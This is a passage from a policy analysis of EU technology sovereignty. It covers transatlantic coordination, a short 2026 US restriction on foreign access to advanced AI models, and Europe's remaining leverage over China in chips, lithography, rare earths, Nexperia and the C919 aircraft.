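5. Working groups of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), the EU–US forum set up in 2021, should coordinate limits on investment in Chinese companies that combine civilian and military work on AI, quantum computing and chips. Yeh and Goodman wanted these by mid-2025. The TTC should also set standards for cellular modules and admit the UK as an observer.

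The EU could carry out most of the fourth recommendation alone. The others depend largely on a willing American government, and the TTC's record gave only modest reason for optimism. It had produced an early-warning system for supply disruptions, a shared method for identifying foreign disinformation, and plans for internet infrastructure in Kenya, Costa Rica and the Philippines. These were useful, but none required either side to spend heavily or give up trade with China.

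The EU and the US differed partly because of commercial interests that a summit between them would not have changed. BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen opposed the EU's car tariffs because they had factories in China and feared retaliation.

### Washington since 2025

Donald Trump won the presidency two months after the brief appeared. The TTC had held its last ministerial meeting under President Biden in Leuven in April 2024. It held none in 2025, and its status since then is unclear. In 2023 Lilkov had hoped it would become a body where the two sides made decisions together.

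The new administration put a 25% tariff on imported cars and parts, which a trade deal later cut to 15% for the EU. Europe had sold the United States 750,000 vehicles worth €39 billion in 2024, so the tariffs threatened the industry that Yeh and Goodman had wanted to protect with American help. CSDS (2025), a Brussels research centre, expected the car tariffs to complicate cooperation but still recommended closer coordination on China's access to advanced chips. Congress has also ended the IRA's tax credits for electric cars, which were part of what Europe was supposed to negotiate over.

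Even on chips, American policy has been erratic. Trump loosened export controls in December 2025 after lobbying by Jensen Huang, the head of chip designer Nvidia, according to GMF's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2026). A House of Representatives committee then voted 42 to 0 for a bill against chip smuggling. A European government wanting to align its controls with Washington's would have to guess whether the president or Congress would prevail.

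Trump has also openly attacked the EU's digital rules, the kind of pressure Lilkov had warned against. ECFR doubts that a different president would change much. European plans now cause some of the friction. The law firm Steptoe expects the "Buy European" parts of the Tech Sovereignty Package to worsen disputes over digital policy.

In June 2026, an American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models showed how suddenly supply can stop. The order of 12 June cited national security and applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). It called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's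 top models* (2026). Two weeks later the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use the models again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says*. The government lifted the restriction entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

The restriction lasted 18 days and did not target Europe in particular, since American customers lost access too. It is therefore weak evidence that Washington would use AI to coerce Europe, but fairly strong evidence that Europeans can't count on uninterrupted supply. They had no say in the decision, and Americans got access back first. According to GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, many Europeans concluded that relying on the United States for AI as well would expose them to further risk.

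### Which partners?

The centre's authors have named different partners over time:

| Publication | Role of the United States | Other partners named |
|---|---|---|
| Lilkov, 2023 | "Key pillar" of Europe's digital agenda | Japan, like-minded countries, partners in Africa |
| Yeh and Goodman, 2024 | Main partner | G7, UK, Vietnam, Malaysia |
| Goodman, 2025 | Possible partner on car tariffs, with doubts about Trump | Japan, South Korea, Canada, Brazil, Turkey |
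| Goodman, 2026 | Not among his examples of trusted suppliers | UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada |

Lilkov and Goodman wrote separate lists, and the centre has adopted neither, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily mean the centre is turning away from Washington. The change within Goodman's own work is more informative. In 2024, most of the plan he proposed with Yeh depended on American cooperation. By July 2025 he was questioning whether the United States would work with the EU at all, though he still wanted to explore a shared tariff on Chinese cars. The countries in his 2026 paper are examples, so he may not have meant to rule the United States out.

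Japan and South Korea can supply batteries in place of China, but no country on the 2026 list can replace the American companies that dominate cloud computing and advanced AI. For these two technologies, Europe has to build its own capacity, depend on the United States, or do some of each.

Blockmans (2026) argues for "selective technological sovereignty" in *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda*, written in November for ICDS, an Estonian think tank. He considers complete self-sufficiency neither realistic nor economically desirable. The EU would reduce its critical dependencies but work with Washington on AI safety, chip supply, cybersecurity, research and trusted digital infrastructure, without the two sides needing identical rules. He thinks the EU can bargain because it has a large market and its own powers over procurement, investment and exports, but he accepts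 that using them could raise costs for European businesses and invite retaliation.

Blockmans bases much of his case on the democratic principles that Europe and the United States share. These principles did not prevent the car tariffs or the order to Anthropic, so they are a poor guarantee of supply. Much of his agenda could still work if the United States proved unreliable. If it stopped sharing AI safety research or warnings about cyberattacks, Europe would lose useful information, but its public services would keep running. Shared digital infrastructure is riskier, for the same reason that American cloud services are.

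## Does China still depend on Europe enough to give the EU leverage?

If Europe can't count on Washington, it has to bargain with China largely on its own. In *Made in China, Powered by Europe*, the May 2026 research paper, Goodman argues that China uses other countries' dependence as a weapon, but its own industry still relies on European firms in a few narrow sectors. This reliance gives the EU strategic leverage, the power to influence China by restricting something it depends on. Goodman thinks the reliance weakens every month and will probably be gone within a decade, so the EU has to use its leverage before it disappears.

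### Rare earths

China's most effective weapon has been its control of rare earth elements, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. Citing Baskaran's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025), Goodman puts China's share at 70% of mining and 90% of refining. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these elements, and several European companies had to halt production. Applicants also have to give China's commerce ministry confidential business details, so Goodman thinks Beijing now understands European supply chains better than the EU does.

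He doubts that Europe was just caught up in a quarrel between China and the United States. He has heard that Indian companies received no licences while South Korean companies faced no restrictions, and he attributes the difference to how much Chinese and Korean industry need each other. If that is right, it supports his main idea, since China would be sparing the countries it depends on. He admits that the evidence is anecdotal.

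In October 2025 China announced much wider rare earth controls, then suspended them for a year after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). They cover dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the magnets of electric cars and wind turbines.

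China has also begun to punish individual European organisations. On 23 July 2026 the EU added 14 Chinese and Hong Kong companies to its sanctions over Russia. The next day China banned exports of dual-use goods to 14 organisations in the EU, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026).

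### What happened at Nexperia

Both sides cut supply in the dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips for cars and industry. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia. According to Goodman, the Dutch government took partial control of Nexperia in 2025 after evidence that Wingtech was endangering Europe's supply. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which had handled about 70% of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Nexperia's Chinese business lost its supply of wafers from Europe.

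Both halves of Nexperia suffered, then found replacements. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the Dutch company lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and booked one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, more than half its annual revenue. It is now adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese business says it went from the wafer cut-off to mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers in under 11 months (Zhang, 2026, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). That claim comes from its top executive via a state newspaper, so it may be flattering.

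The dispute over Nexperia's ownership continues. On 11 November 2026 an Amsterdam court confirmed that the officials it had appointed to oversee the company could look for outside investors. It also ordered Wingtech not to interfere, with fines of up to €300 million if it does (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks its Dutch and Chinese halves could reunite, but says the Dutch half has gained customers who want a supply chain independent of China (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

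Using leverage can also destroy it, as happened here, and "use it or lose it" leaves this out. A cut-off gives the other side an urgent reason to find another supplier, which seems to take about a year for simple chips. Europe's leverage would last longer with products that are much harder to copy.

### China's AI and chip targets

Chips are Goodman's leading example of such a product. China's government wants AI in use across 90% of the economy by 2030, and AI needs chips. He cites a 2024 forecast from Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese chip output will reach $183.7 billion in 2030, up from $48.3 billion in 2015, and meet 75% of domestic demand. China would then have 27% to 28% of the world market, against a target of 43%. It is further behind on the most advanced chips. Goodman quotes estimates that Nvidia's chips are about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's national champion,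 and will be seven times as powerful by 2027.

The 75% figure covers chips of every kind, so China could reach it and still lack the advanced ones used to train large AI models. The 90% target is for AI use, and many uses need only a modest model and chip. In November 2026 TechNode reported that Huawei's Kirin 9050 processor could run a 30-billion-parameter model on the device, and that Alibaba had opened a preview of its new Qwen4-Max model. A shortage of the best chips slows China's AI companies, but it doesn't allow Europe to block the 2030 target.

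Much of the advantage in advanced chips lies outside Europe. Nvidia is American, and Taiwan's TSMC makes its chips. Europe has ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML also makes more than 90% of sales of the best previous-generation machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Japan's Nikon makes the rest.

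### What ASML could still withhold

ASML is already barred from selling EUV machines to China, so the EU can't threaten to stop those sales. It could offer to allow them, but that would strengthen the competitor Goodman wants to restrain. Washington would also object, and it has power over ASML's American suppliers.

That leaves the older DUV machines, some of which ASML is still allowed to sell to China. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Ending these sales would hurt both Chinese chip plants and ASML, Europe's most valuable technology supplier. The EU may lose this leverage before it can use it, because the US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict DUV sales further. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, says this would speed up China's work on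 its own machines. Christophe Fouquet, its chief executive, sees no competitive threat from Chinese manufacturers because they have made little progress and lack motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). The Nexperia case suggests that Dassen has a point, although ASML has a commercial interest in opposing a ban.

How long the dependence lasts is partly a question of engineering. Goodman relays a Reuters report from December 2025 that Huawei had reverse-engineered an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and second-hand parts, and hoped to produce chips with it by 2028. Since then:

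- Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, has confirmed that China is developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).
- The Chinese EUV prototype had still made no chips in August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.
- A Shanghai start-up has shown an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. It is three to five years from mass production, reports Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*.
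- China has begun to produce its own advanced DUV machines, according to Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. James puts output at five a year, against ASML's 130.
- The leading Chinese DUV machine uses lenses from the German company Zeiss that are meant only for ASML, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*.

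Chip plants also can't easily replace ASML's machines one at a time, because mixing lithography machines from different suppliers reduces accuracy and the share of usable chips. Goodman's "within the next decade" therefore looks reasonable for lithography, and nothing reported in 2026 suggests China will catch up in the next year or two. But where Europe has already cut off supply, China's dependence gives it little to bargain with, however long that dependence lasts.

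### Robots, car chips, quantum and 6G

Since 2021 China has installed about half of the world's new industrial robots. Its manufacturers are catching up, but they still import precision parts. In 2022 Japanese and European companies had 90% of the Chinese market for high-end ball screws, which move a robot's arms and legs.

Several of the robotics companies Goodman lists, including ABB, Rollvis and Maxon, are Swiss, so the EU can't control their exports. He makes a similar mistake on medicines, where he credits "EU companies" with 51% of the world vaccine market. Of the three he names, only Sanofi is from the EU, while GSK is British and Merck is American. The EU therefore has less leverage than Europe as a whole, and to use the rest it would have to persuade non-EU governments that have their own trade with China to protect.

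He is more cautious about car chips. BYD, Geely and other Chinese carmakers buy chips from the European producers Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics. But he thinks the EU is unlikely to use this leverage, because customers in China, some of them European carmakers, account for so much of these firms' business.

Goodman describes cooperation more than dependence in quantum computing and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. Companies in Italy and Spain work with Chinese quantum firms, while several other EU countries have introduced export controls. Ericsson and Nokia belong to the group that coordinates China's 6G tests. But in 2025, China began security reviews of state-backed contracts with both companies. Goodman suggests this may be because China no longer needs their expertise.

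### The C919 engines

The paper's clearest example of successful leverage comes from the United States. COMAC, China's state aircraft manufacturer, wants its C919 to compete with the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 MAX. It had more than 1,000 orders but, by Goodman's count, had built only 16 aircraft. In May 2025 the US Department of Commerce suspended the licences of General Electric and other American suppliers, including General Electric's licence to export engines for the C919. It restored them a little over a month later, reportedly in return for Chinese exports of rare earths.

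The United States could do this because COMAC had no other engine ready and a single department could stop and restart the supply. The exchange got materials moving again, but it did not deter China from announcing its widest rare earth controls that October.

The EU has similar leverage over the C919 aircraft. More than a quarter of the suppliers on a 2020 list for the plane come from EU countries. The French company Safran makes the engines with General Electric, and Liebherr of Germany supplies the landing gear. Goodman cites Rhodium Group research that found China made slow progress in replacing foreign suppliers between 2020 and 2024, and none in materials and components.

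But the Commission couldn't copy what Washington did, because member states grant export licences. France would have to act against Safran and Germany against Liebherr. Goodman also wants the EU to extend export controls to civil aircraft parts, which implies that many of them need no licence today, so governments would have no licence to suspend. A single country could perhaps hold up production, since an airliner needs landing gear, but it would then face China's retaliation alone, much as the Dutch did over Nexperia. China, the world's second-largest aviation market, could order fewer Airbuses. Delaying a programme that has delivered so few aircraft might not be worth that risk.

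The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law, allows the EU to respond jointly to economic pressure with tariffs, export restrictions and other measures. No single country has a veto, because a qualified majority of governments can decide that coercion has taken place. Goodman wants governments to start building that majority now, so that they are ready for any further Chinese restrictions on rare earths. This would save time, because the procedure begins with an investigation and can take months. But he doesn't say how severe a restriction would have to be, so it is unclear whether, for example, the July 2026 ban on exports to 14 organisations would count.

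The EU may be able to make a deal without making threats. On 15 October 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would keep approving rare earth licences for Europe and asked for help in return with Chinese companies' applications for European dual-use goods, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). *Glädjebesked för EU* (Stenlund, 2026) adds that the offer doesn't depend on an extension of the truce with Washington. The offer suggests that China still wants things from Europe that it can't easily get elsewhere, which supports Goodman's case better than some of his own examples do. National governments would still have to decide which licences to offer in exchange.

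### Promote, protect, partner

Goodman groups his recommendations under the three headings of the EU's economic security strategy.

Under "promote", he wants to bar Chinese institutions linked to the military from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Companies funded by the programme would have to prioritise research and supply chains in Europe or repay the money. He counts 583 Chinese participants in current or past EU-funded projects. The EU has already excluded Chinese entities from large parts of the programme, according to *Shepherded by Brussels, Europe awakens to Chinese technology* (Arcesati, 2026). He also supports "Buy European" rules for critical goods, with an exception for trusted partners, and minimum targets for moving medical supply chains back to Europe or to friendly countries. Companies with most of their supply chain in China would have to report on it to the Commission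 every year. This last proposal would cost little and should probably come first, because the EU can't judge a threat or a trade without knowing who would run short of which goods.

The "protect" list is the longest. Besides the Anti-Coercion Instrument and controls on aircraft parts, it includes screening of investment in quantum computing, a ban on moving Europeans' genetic data outside the EU, and limits on professional services for Chinese companies that threaten European industry. Chip engineers would have to wait several years before joining a non-European competitor. Former ASML engineers reportedly worked on Huawei's prototype, which shows why he wants this. He takes Taiwan as his model, but the Taiwanese rule he describes covers moves to Chinese companies, while his wording would also make a Dutch engineer wait to join an American or Korean one. A narrower rule would protect nearly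 as much and deter fewer people from the profession.

Under "partner", he proposes that the EU and countries with preferential access to its market adopt shared tariffs, starting with electric cars. He also proposes minerals agreements with Australia and Canada.

Few of these measures are leverage as he uses the term. Most would protect Europe whatever China did, which may be worthwhile but gives Beijing no reason to change. The clearest example is his proposal that the EU's aviation regulator refuse to consider approving the C919 for at least ten years. China would gain nothing by making concessions, because the regulator would still refuse. The EU would have more leverage with an approval process it could speed up or slow down. The recommendations address chips, his leading example of dependence, mainly through the rule for engineers.

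### Would 27 governments hold together?

Goodman considers access to the single market the EU's greatest source of leverage, ahead of any technology. China makes more than it can sell at home and needs European buyers. Its trade surplus with the EU passed €300 billion in the first eleven months of 2025. He also writes that China's exports to the EU reached $1 trillion in that period, but in the headline he cites, that figure is China's overall trade surplus. The EU would keep this market leverage even after Chinese engineers learned to build a lithography machine, so the deadline in his argument applies only to leverage from technology.

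Using the market as leverage requires governments to stay united when China retaliates, and critics doubt they would. Goodman replies that the EU has done unlikely things before. It imposed tariffs on Chinese electric cars despite opposition from Germany and the car industry, and it kept a common position throughout the Brexit negotiations, even though some members bore more of the cost than others.

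The tariffs are a weak precedent for using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which needs a majority in favour. Only ten governments voted for the tariffs in October 2024, and they took effect because there were too few opponents to block them. Unity was also easier over Brexit, because every member had an interest in showing that leaving the EU was damaging, while several now compete for Chinese factories. Goodman reports allegations that China rewarded Spain and Hungary with investment for opposing the car tariffs and threatened to cancel projects in Italy, which had supported them. The EU set up a €5.4 billion fund for the countries that Brexit hit hardest. A similar fund for victims of Chinese retaliation would make unity more likely, but Goodman doesn't propose one.

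Germany's position may be changing for commercial reasons. In May 2026 Sander Tordoir, chief economist at the Centre for European Reform (CER), was still asking whether Germany would join France and the Commission in defending the European market (CER, *Von der Leyen gears up for fight over China trade ties*, 2026). By July he was describing a "change of heart" in Berlin, brought on by a "dramatic" collapse in German exports to China (CER, *Why Europe is facing up to the China shock now*, 2026). As Germany sells less to China, it has less to lose from a Chinese boycott and can more easily vote for tougher measures.
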